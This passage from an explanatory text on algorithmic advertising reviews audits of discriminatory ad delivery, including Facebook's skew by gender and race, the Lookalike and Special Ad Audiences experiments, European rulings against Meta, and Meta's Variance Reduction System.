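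The founders of Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that they had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, without regard to first names. This favors the click explanation, but it is the company's own account, and last names also correlate with race in the United States. Clicks on each ad may also have been too sparse to produce the pattern, because each ad was tied to an exact first and last name and few people search for any one private individual. The system would probably have had to combine clicks across many names to learn a racial pattern, and only Google could say whether it did. Sweeney did not have the upload records and click logs that would settle the question.

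### Labels for sale

Some advertising products openly name the sensitive attributes they target. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analyzes a list of 650,000 *audience segments*, groups of people whom advertisers could pay to reach through Xandr, Microsoft's ad platform. The privacy researcher Wolfie Christl found the list on Xandr's public website. The segments included heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests, people with an interest in brain tumors, people prone to depression, "Struggling Elders" and a target list for an ADHD drug marked "NO COLORADO", apparently because of that state's privacy law.

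The list of segments came from 93 data suppliers, and companies owned by Oracle supplied more than a third of it. An advertiser who buys a segment named for an attribute has chosen to act on that attribute, so there is no need to infer intent from a pattern of ads.

People in a segment may not have the attribute it names. The Markup says that someone who reads an article about depression because a friend is ill could end up in a depression segment. One reader, Paul Bowers, got his data from the grocery chain Food Lion and found that he was labeled "Tough Times", a segment for older people on low incomes. He said the income figures were far too low and guessed that the label was based on his store's neighborhood. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association, said that some segments are modeled and don't necessarily rely on sensitive data, which suggests that a health label may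 sometimes be a statistical guess.

The file dates from May 2021. Microsoft removed it after The Markup got in touch. Experian, the company behind "Tough Times", said the example segments The Markup had sent it were outdated and no longer available to clients. Christl reports in *The Xandr File* that the publication led to further investigations in several countries.

### After Gmail

The Gmail audits describe a system that no longer exists. Google shut down the ads in November 2014, which ended the Sunlight experiment, and in June 2017 it announced that it would stop using the content of personal Gmail accounts to personalize ads. But other platforms still learn from clicks, which can reveal money trouble about as well as emails can.

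In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal Meta documents, that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's personalization system selects ads based on users' interests. In the documents, Meta also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud. He said the 10% figure was rough and too broad because it counted many legitimate ads.

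Reuters' account fits the ranking method described earlier. Someone who clicks on a fake offer of debt relief has probably worried about debt, and may be easier to deceive than most. The scammer can target everyone and leave it to the platform to find the victims. The Columbia team could neither confirm nor exclude this mechanism, the second explanation for the car loan ads. For the scam ads, the evidence comes from inside the company.

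### Ads and chatbot conversations

People tell chatbots about symptoms, debts and court dates in full sentences, so a conversation can reveal at least as much as an inbox. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalize posts and ads in most countries. It said it would not base ads on conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation, political views, ethnic origin and trade union membership.

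OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It said it would not show ads near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health and politics, or to users it believed to be under 18, and that advertisers would not see conversations. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it could choose ads based on the current conversation, past chats and how the user had responded to earlier ads.

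Neither company's list mentioned debt or criminal charges, although both gave their topics as examples, so the full rules may cover more. Google's old promise for Gmail had included sensitive financial categories. Meta's rule restricts which conversations may influence ads, wherever those ads appear, while OpenAI's, as announced, restricts where ads may appear. OpenAI's rule by itself would therefore not stop a chat about an illness from influencing an ad shown later beside a chat about travel.

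A ban on topics also works only if the system recognizes them. A filter that easily catches a question about chemotherapy is less likely to catch requests for soft foods, headscarves and a letter asking an employer for six weeks off, although together they suggest cancer. If those conversations can still be used to choose ads, a system trained on clicks can learn which ads people who make such requests tend to click on. Researchers could test this with the XRay method, by placing conversations instead of emails in overlapping sets of accounts.

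## Facebook's ad delivery and the race and gender of who sees an ad

Researchers who buy the ads themselves can separate the effects of delivery from those of targeting, which the audits of Google's ads could rarely do. In the best-known such experiment, *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. The US housing department had just sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads, and Facebook had responded that the department had "no evidence" of the Facebook delivery system's role in discrimination.

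### How identical targeting reaches different people

As on Instagram, an ad's score in Facebook's auction combined the bid, the predicted response and a measure of quality. The quality measure included relevance, or how interesting a given user would find the ad. Facebook charged less to deliver ads with high relevance scores.

Facebook did not publish its full auction formula, but a simplified auction shows how a small difference in predicted click rates can produce a large difference in who sees an ad. Suppose a job ad bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click. The ad's value is then 1.2 cents per view by a man and 1.0 cent per view by a woman, and it wins a slot if no rival ad has a higher value. Suppose also that, for men and women alike, the best rival's value is below 1.0 cent in 10% of slots and below 1.2 cents in 30%. The ad wins three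 times as many slots among men, so if equal numbers of men and women are online, its audience is 75% male. If everyone had seen the ad, men would have made up only 55% of the people who clicked.

The audience can also tilt when men and women are equally likely to click, if rival advertisers pay more to reach women.

### The effect of the budget

Lambrecht and colleagues had suspected this second mechanism in an earlier experiment. Their ads about careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw the ads clicked more often than men did. They guessed that ads cost more to show to women.

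To test the guess, Ali's team ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, changing nothing else. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all American users and −0.73 when it targeted people whose phone numbers the team had generated at random. Advertisers who want to reach both sexes equally can therefore fail because of the budget they choose. In the later tests, the team ran the ads it was comparing at the same time and with the same budget, so that competition affected them equally.

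### Pictures that people could not see

The content of an ad had a much larger effect. The team ran an ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, both open to all American adults. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. The team then removed parts of each ad to see which mattered. With only the web link left, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline changed little. Adding the picture changed the shares to 91% and 5%.

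The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. When the team swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. These results suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures, though it might instead have been reacting quickly to the first few clicks.

*Discrimination through optimization* describes a way to separate the two explanations. Some image formats store a transparency value for every pixel. The team chose five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares to users, but the image files still contained the pictures. The researchers confirmed how the copies looked by targeting the ads at themselves. They ran ads with the ten visible pictures, the ten transparent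 copies and five blank images, all with the same headline, text and link.

The transparent copies reached the same mix of men and women as the visible originals. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was roughly 60% men for ads with masculine pictures and roughly 45% men for ads with feminine ones. The gap was narrower in the smaller phone-number audience, at 43% and 39%, perhaps because Facebook had fewer people to choose from.

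The images in these ads all looked like the same white square to viewers, so viewers' reactions can't explain the gap. Facebook's software must have classified the image file and predicted who would find the ad relevant before anyone responded. The invented platform had to show the defense lawyer's ad to everyone for a while to learn who clicked. A system that recognizes what is in a picture can skip this trial by applying what it learned from earlier ads with similar pictures. Facebook's system presumably still learned the link between such pictures and men or women from people's past behavior.

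### Measuring race without asking for it

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but it does not report race. The team inferred race using public voter records from North Carolina, which list the race that voters gave when they registered. It uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook does report where people saw an ad, so the team counted a view in Raleigh as a view by a white person and a view in Charlotte as a view by a Black person. In a second list, the team reversed the regions.

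The team reports a skew only when two ads that run at the same time for the same list reach different proportions of Black and white voters. An uneven audience for a single ad is not enough evidence, since more voters of one race may use Facebook.

The audience for three ads for lists of best-selling albums was 45% white for a general top 30, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. The team accepts that the relevance system could have been working as intended in these cases, and it then studied job and housing ads, in which American law prohibits discrimination.

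### Jobs and homes

The team advertised 11 kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, each with five different pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. All 55 ads had the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases:

- ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white;
- ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female;
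- ads for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black.

Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The team cautions that other ads for lumber jobs might reach different audiences.

The racial figures for jobs are weaker than the figures for gender. For the job ads, the team used a third, larger list on which every white voter lived in one set of regions and every Black voter in the other. If people around Charlotte are more interested in driving taxis than people around Raleigh, whatever their race, the result would look the same. (The album ads used this list too, but regional taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 67 percentage points.)

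The team avoided this problem with its housing ads by running each one on both of the smaller lists. The estimated audience was 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale. A plain ad linking to google.com reached about the same share of Black users as the luxury rental ad. The luxury ad's audience was therefore close to the norm for these lists, while the audience for the cheap houses skewed toward white users.

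### What Facebook knew

Facebook users declared their gender and age but not their race. The system therefore did not need proxies for gender, although an advertiser who targets everyone has not asked for gender to affect who sees the ad.

Race fits the subject of proxies better than gender does, but Facebook had some information about it. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities", a label that Facebook itself assigned to users. *Discrimination through optimization* lists race among the characteristics that Facebook infers or gets from other companies. It is unknown whether the delivery system used any such label, but it could have produced the same skew without one, from music pages, location and past clicks.

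The claim of different treatment has much better support here than in the Gmail or Netflix cases, because the team controlled the targeting and measured who saw each ad. The album ads also make it very likely that race was predictable from Facebook's data. There is no sign that anyone at Facebook wanted lumber jobs to go to white men. The transparent pictures show that the system classified images, but not how it internally represented the people who saw them.

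### Jobs with the same requirements

Employers may legally prefer qualified applicants, so Facebook could argue that its system had merely found people suited to each job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ. One pair of ads was for delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where most are women. Someone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries, so a gap between the two ads' audiences can't come from qualifications.

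The researchers ran the ads in each pair at the same time for the same gender-balanced audience. On Facebook, the ad for the job whose existing workforce had more women was shown to a higher proportion of women. On LinkedIn, they found no significant skew using the same method. This makes it harder to argue that such skew is unavoidable in job advertising, though it doesn't prove that LinkedIn's delivery is neutral.

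An advertiser who asks for clicks or applications is asking the platform to find people likely to respond, and men and women may respond at different rates. Imana and colleagues say it may be unclear who is legally responsible if the ad then reaches more of one gender than the other.

### For-profit colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann adapted their earlier method to race and education. American for-profit colleges have a record of recruiting heavily among racial minorities, and studies link these colleges to higher loan defaults and lower earnings than comparable colleges. Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers asked whether Meta's ad delivery would reproduce this difference.

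The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public universities that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Each pair of ads had nearly identical headlines and a picture of a campus or logo, with no people in it. The audiences contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina, and they repeated every test with the regions reversed.

| For-profit college (Black students) | Public university (Black students) | Tests in which the for-profit ad reached a significantly larger share of Black users |
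|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 |

The remaining test showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. In one of the Strayer tests, the share of Black viewers was 7 percentage points higher for the for-profit college. Every ad reached at least 1,500 people, and with samples that large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tests. The researchers also used pictures from the colleges' real ads, which more often showed Black students at the for-profit colleges and white students at the public ones. With those pictures, the gap for this pair grew to 11 points, and all three pairs showed a significant skew.

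Another test used ads for private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one comparison, Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University and 44% of the audience for Colorado State. Facebook could still deliver a college's ads to the audience it used to recruit from, even if the college now targets everyone equally. The researchers ran these ads between April 2023 and April 2024, when Meta was introducing a system to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit ads. That system did not cover education ads.

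### Errors in the auditor's own labels

Like the platform, auditors who study race have to infer an attribute they were not given. North Carolina voters state their own race, so when auditors infer a viewer's race from location, the main source of error is travel. In Ali's experiments, about 10% of views came from outside the expected regions. The team could not assign a race to these views, but they are easy to exclude. The error is harder to detect when a Black voter from Raleigh sees the ad on a trip to Charlotte, because the method counts that viewer as white.

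Reversing the regions keeps differences between places from looking like differences between races. Imana and colleagues also repeated their experiment with whole states in place of media regions. Neither step corrects the label of an individual viewer, but simple algebra shows what wrong labels do to the result. Let t be the true share of Black people among an ad's viewers. Let e be the fraction of Black viewers whom the auditor counts as white, and f the fraction of white viewers whom the auditor counts as Black. The measured share m is then

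m = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)f = f + (1 − e − f)t

If the error rates are the same for both ads in a pair, the first f disappears when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

measured gap = (1 − e − f) × true gap

With 10% errors in each direction, a true gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 8, so random errors tend to hide a skew and can't create one. The auditor can correct the estimate by dividing by 0.8 if the error rates are known from another source. The audit also needs about 56% more viewers to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

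The correction fails if the error rate differs between ads. Most American states do not record race on the voter roll, so an auditor there might guess it from names and neighborhoods. The auditor would then often misclassify Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods as white. If the platform also uses location, it may show them different ads from other Black users, and the error rate would then differ between the ads' audiences.

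### Do the ads simply follow people's interests?

When the British campaign group Global Witness complained about the skew in who saw job ads, a Facebook spokesperson replied that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". If more men than women want to work in the lumber industry, an accurate system will show lumber job ads to more men, so a skew can occur without anyone having made a mistake.

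Some of the evidence contradicts the idea that differences in interest explain who sees an ad. Changing only the budget shifted an ad's audience from mostly men to mostly women, and people's interest in the ad can't have depended on what the advertiser paid. Interest also doesn't explain why the science career ads reached fewer women than men, even though women were more likely to click on them.

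Other results are also compatible with real differences in users' interests. The transparent pictures show that Facebook predicts interest in advance, but those predictions may be right on average. Pairing jobs or colleges rules out differences in qualifications but not in taste. Women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, and Black users may be more familiar with Strayer than white users are. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college's brand could play a part, and tried to limit its effect by choosing colleges that are not elite and advertising them far from their campuses.

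Click rates don't settle whether the skew reflects what men and women are interested in. When Ali's team swapped the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures, the audiences reversed, but neither men's nor women's click rates changed significantly. If interest explained the skew, we would expect men to click less on an ad that suddenly showed cosmetics. But because Facebook picks the viewers, it may have shown the ad after the swap to the few men who like such pictures, and their click rate is weak evidence about men in general. A clean test would show each ad to a random sample of men and women and compare the clicks. Meta could easily run this test, but outside advertisers can't order it from Facebook.

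Real differences in interest probably explain part of the skew, but nobody outside Meta has measured how much. They are a poor justification for a very large skew, because the auction can turn a small difference in interest into a large difference in audience. In the simplified auction, men were only 1.2 times as likely to click, but the audience was three-quarters male, because the ad won or lost each slot outright and a small lead decided many of them. A woman who wants to work in a lumber yard gets the same prediction as people who resemble her. In print, she could have bought a magazine aimed at men and read its job ads. On Facebook, she has no way to see the ads the system doesn't show her, and the employer doesn't know that she never saw them.

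### What a person's ads reveal

If ad delivery varies with personal traits, the ads someone sees contain information about that person. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested how much of that information a language model can recover. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the ads that individual Australians had seen over time, had it infer facts about each person, and compared its answers with guesses based on Australian population statistics.

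The model predicted a person's political party correctly 41.6% of the time from their full ad history, far better than the statistical guesses. It did markedly better with the full history than with single browsing sessions, as one would expect if each ad adds a little information.

The model was wrong about most people's party. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed members of a group and false additions to it, was 25.8%. That is too unreliable for judging an individual, but might be good enough for sending political messages to thousands of people. The result also doesn't show whether the pattern came from ad delivery or from advertisers' targeting. A party that buys ads only in certain districts, or only for certain ages, would produce the same kind of pattern. Either way, any program that can record the ads in a person's browser could reveal something about their politics, even if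 they keep their politics off their profile.

### The Dutch and French decisions

By 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, had replicated Ali's findings with European users. Global Witness ran its own tests in the Netherlands and five other countries, and filed the complaints that led to official decisions (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw ads for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

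On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by gender. Discrimination is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The institute held that showing job ads to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. It found that the Global Witness tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute and did not. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

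This approach largely avoids the argument over interests, because the complainants did not have to prove why men saw the mechanic ads. Meta, which has the data, had to justify the result. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that gender can be an input to the algorithm but did not refute that using it could promote stereotypes.

Berty Bannor is a legal specialist at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organization that brought the case with Global Witness. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Bannor said that at the hearing Meta had named age, interests, location and gender as inputs but had not mentioned religion, race or ethnic origin. Bannor suspects that these also affect delivery, but the tests could only measure gender and age. The ads had also reached some age groups more than others,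 but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion about gender on October 10, 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to explain how it would do so, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options". The complainants said this appeared to be the first such decision by a European regulator, but the Dutch institute had decided the same way eight months earlier.

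In the interview, Bannor described the Dutch decision as a precedent but did not mention any change Meta had made because of it. Bannor also did not mention a French follow-up, though the deadline had passed nine months earlier. Meta has publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by gender. That restriction applies in the United States, Canada and the European Union, and it limits what advertisers can ask for. In all of these experiments, the researchers had asked for both men and women, or both Black and white users, and the skew arose afterward.

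## Facebook's similar-audience tool with the demographic inputs removed

Facebook has also restricted which inputs its own software may use. From 2019 it offered two versions of an audience-building tool, one with demographic inputs and one without. Researchers could give both versions the same data and compare the results, which is the closest thing to a field experiment on fairness through unawareness.

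### Lookalike Audiences and the 2019 settlement

An advertiser can give Facebook a list of existing customers, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, which Facebook matches to user accounts. Its Lookalike Audiences tool then finds other users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list, and the advertiser can target them. The new audience contains at least 1% of the chosen country's population, or 2.3 million people in the United States, however short the list is. Facebook's documentation names only demographic information and interests as examples of the tool's inputs.

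In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization, and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and real estate brokers exclude protected groups from housing ads. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook created a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers using it could not target ads by age, gender or zip code, or to an area less than 15 miles in radius.

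Lookalike Audiences could have undermined these limits, since an employer with a mostly male workforce could have uploaded a list of its staff and reached mostly men. Facebook therefore replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers used the new tool in the same way, but its algorithm did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, interests or zip code.

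Race was not among the removed inputs because Facebook had no field for it, but zip code, school and interests can all be proxies for race. The new tool was therefore also a test of whether removing the most obvious proxies is enough.

### The same list in both tools

Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two tools between October and December 2019. They drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, ranging from all women to all men, and gave each list to both tools. They then showed the same ad, for Google's search engine, to every resulting audience. They could not use a job ad, because Facebook automatically detects those and would not have let one run with a Lookalike audience.

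When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% through Special Ad Audiences, which ignores gender. When it contained only men, the audiences were over 99% men with Lookalike and over 95% with Special Ad. Removing the demographic inputs more than doubled the share of men in the audience built from the all-female list, from 3.9% to 8.8%. But switching from the all-female to the all-male list still raised the share of men by about 86 percentage points with Special Ad, roughly nine-tenths of the increase of about 95 points with Lookalike.

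The results for age were similar. The team made six lists, each covering one age range, and both tools produced audiences of roughly the same age as the people on the list. The tools differed most for the list of people over 65, where the average viewer was up to six years younger with Special Ad Audiences.

These figures describe who saw the ad, so they include any skew from delivery. That may be why the Lookalike audience was about 70% men even when the source list had equal numbers of men and women. But delivery should affect both tools equally, and it can't explain why the Special Ad results changed with the list.

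A random list of women is an unusually hard test of such a tool. The women on it have little in common except being registered to vote in New York, so most of the qualities they share will be more common among women than men. A shop's customers also share an interest in what the shop sells, which gives the tool something else to match.

The team also tried a more realistic list, of Facebook's own employees. It generated every address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", about 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. For comparison, the team made a second list of 11,000 users from random phone numbers. It gave both lists to the Special Ad tool and ran a generic job ad to each resulting audience, at the same time and with the same budget. The audience based on employees was 88% men, compared with 54% for the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the employee-based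 audience, compared with 15% of the other.

Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, so the ad's audience was more skewed than the workforce. One possible reason is that employees with short email addresses are not typical of the workforce. The tool also selects only the users most similar to the list, so a group that is somewhat more similar on average can make up most of the top 1%. Sapiezynski's team did not test these explanations and cautions that one experiment can't show how large the effect would be for other employers.

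### Race and political party

Facebook doesn't report viewers' race or politics, so the team relied on Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day. Advertisers can see these estimates before an ad runs, including how they change when a list of people is excluded. The team built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then used the estimates to measure how much each audience overlapped with reference lists of 900,000 other Black voters and 900,000 other white voters.

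In one example, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on the white reference list. It could reach 397,000 people in a Lookalike audience, or 360,000 if the advertiser excluded the white reference list. About 37,000 people were therefore in both the list and the audience, or 46% of the 81,000. The team used the same method for registered Democrats and Republicans.

| Source list | Tool | Share of the same group's reference list in the audience | Share of the other group's | Ratio |
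|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

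Most of the overlaps are smaller for Special Ad Audiences, perhaps because the tool doesn't use zip codes and so finds fewer people in North Carolina, but the ratios are no lower. When the team repeated the race test with other random lists, the Special Ad Audiences based on white voters were as skewed as the Lookalike ones, and those based on Black voters were slightly more skewed.

The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender because it covers only people on the reference lists. Most of the 2.3 million people in each audience are not on those lists, so their race is unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. One advantage of the method is that no ad ran, so the skew can't have come from ad delivery.

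### A second study of race

The computer scientist Jinyan Zang repeated the race test in January 2020 and January 2021, using reference lists of a million Black and a million white voters. Zang's paper, *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, reports the share of people in the overlap who were the same race as those on the source list. If the tool had no skew, that share would be 50%.

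| Source list | Lookalike, 2020 | Lookalike, 2021 | Special Ad, 2020 | Special Ad, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 83% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| White voters | 73% | 71% | 83% | 81% |

For white voters, the tool with fewer inputs had the larger skew in both years. Zang also tried lists of people whose names or zip codes were typical of their race. When the list contained white voters from zip codes that were more than 90% white, the Special Ad figure for 2021 rose from 81% to 91%. The tool did not consider zip codes, so it must have picked up other differences between these people and white voters who live elsewhere.

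Removing the inputs may have worked better for Asian voters. In 2021, Lookalike audiences based on them were between 68% and 100% Asian by this measure, while Special Ad audiences were between 36% and 44%, close to the 33% expected with no skew. But these figures are less precise, because the reference list contained only 50,000 Asian voters and Facebook rounds its estimates to the nearest thousand. The results for Hispanic voters were erratic. On a measure where 50% means no skew, Special Ad audiences based on people with typically Hispanic names scored 47% in 2020 and 82% in 2021.

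Zang could not determine which data produced the skew, but suggests several possible sources, including the websites people visit, the devices they use and their friends. On average, white Americans' social networks are 91% white and Black Americans' are 83% Black, and a social network company has a record of those friendships even if it never asks about race.

The study also shows how removing a label can backfire. Until August 2020, advertisers of most products could target a category called "African American (US)", which Facebook assigned by behavior. In North Carolina it covered 43% of Black voters and 39% of white voters, so it was a poor guide to race. After Facebook withdrew it, advertisers could still choose people interested in "African-American Culture", a category that covered 37% of Black voters and only 8% of white voters. (Facebook blocked both options for housing, job and credit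 ads.)

### A correctly built tool

Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the skew in Special Ad Audiences to the way complex algorithmic systems work. They do not believe that Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the 2019 settlement. If they are right, the settlement's requirement was inadequate, because the tool met it and still produced skewed audiences.

Facebook removed gender from the inputs so that the tool would not use it, and there is no sign that anyone there was trying to predict it. But gender must have been predictable from the remaining data, or the audiences could not have matched the gender makeup of the source lists so closely. The evidence that the tool selected people differently is strong for gender and age, and weaker for race and politics. The experiments do not show whether the tool represented any of these attributes internally.

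### The 2022 settlement

Sapiezynski and colleagues suggested that, for the time being, Facebook should withdraw both audience tools for housing, job and credit ads and stop optimizing the delivery of those ads. On June 21, 2022, following an earlier discrimination charge by the housing department, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a less drastic settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and had to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022).

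The new settlement required Meta to estimate the sensitive attributes that the 2019 settlement had tried to keep out of the software, and to check the results. Meta (2023) acknowledged the reason for the change, which was that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even if advertisers can't target by gender, age or zip code.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

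Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System for American housing ads in January 2023. It had extended the system to job and credit ads by October, according to its civil rights chief, Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

1. The advertiser declares that an ad is for housing, a job or credit. Meta also looks for undeclared ads of these kinds and refuses to run them.
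2. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all the ads shown to these people went to each gender and each racial group. This is the target for the new ad.
3. Once enough people have seen the ad, the system compares its actual audience with the target.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users to bring the two closer together, and keeps measuring while the ad runs.

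The system measures the difference between the target and the actual audience by a quantity called variance, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|

The sum runs over the groups. If the target is half men and half women, and 60% of an ad's views come from women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This is the fraction of views that would have to move from one group to another to meet the target.

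Meta estimates race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with census figures for the area where they live. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain zip code. For someone with that surname and zip code, the odds of being Black are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, which gives a probability of 73%. The 2019 settlement had removed zip code because it can reveal race, which is also why it is useful here. Meta adds random noise to the totals to make individuals harder to identify.

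The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and an embedding of the user, but no individual's race or gender. A model trained on past data then predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. This can work only if the embedding carries some information about race and gender, so the correction depends on the same redundant encoding that caused Special Ad Audiences to fail.

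### Targets and results

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Views the ad received | Gender variance up to 10% | Gender variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked compliance every four months. In 2023 it twice confirmed that Meta had met the targets, according to Austin. But Imana and colleagues point out that the firm recalculated the variance from totals Meta supplied, had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

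Imana's team ran its own test by buying pairs of identical ads and declaring one ad in each pair to be for housing, which switched the system on for that ad. The ads were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta might have rejected a housing ad that wasn't declared as one. Each ad cost $20, ran for a day and targeted equal numbers of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's voter records.

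The system reduced the racial skew. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less room to improve on gender, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The team did not know Meta's targets, so it estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been. Still, ads as different as those for golf and the hair product ended up with similar audiences, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

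The system seemed to have much less effect on job and credit ads, where Meta had adopted it voluntarily, than on housing ads. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair product ad's audience without the system, 43–44% when the team declared the ad as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. The team tested only this one ad, but each comparison used three different audiences.

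### What the targets leave out

The settlement's targets are measured in views rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which has no gender skew by this measure.

The targets also don't require anyone to see more ads. In the simplified auction described earlier, a job ad won 30% of the slots among men and 10% among women because men were 1.2 times as likely to click. With 10,000 slots for each sex and one slot per person, 3,000 men and 1,000 women see the ad. The platform can raise the bid for women by 20%, so that 3,000 of each see it, or lower the bid for men by a sixth, so that 1,000 of each do. Both changes eliminate the variance, but lowering the bid for men doesn't help any woman find a job.

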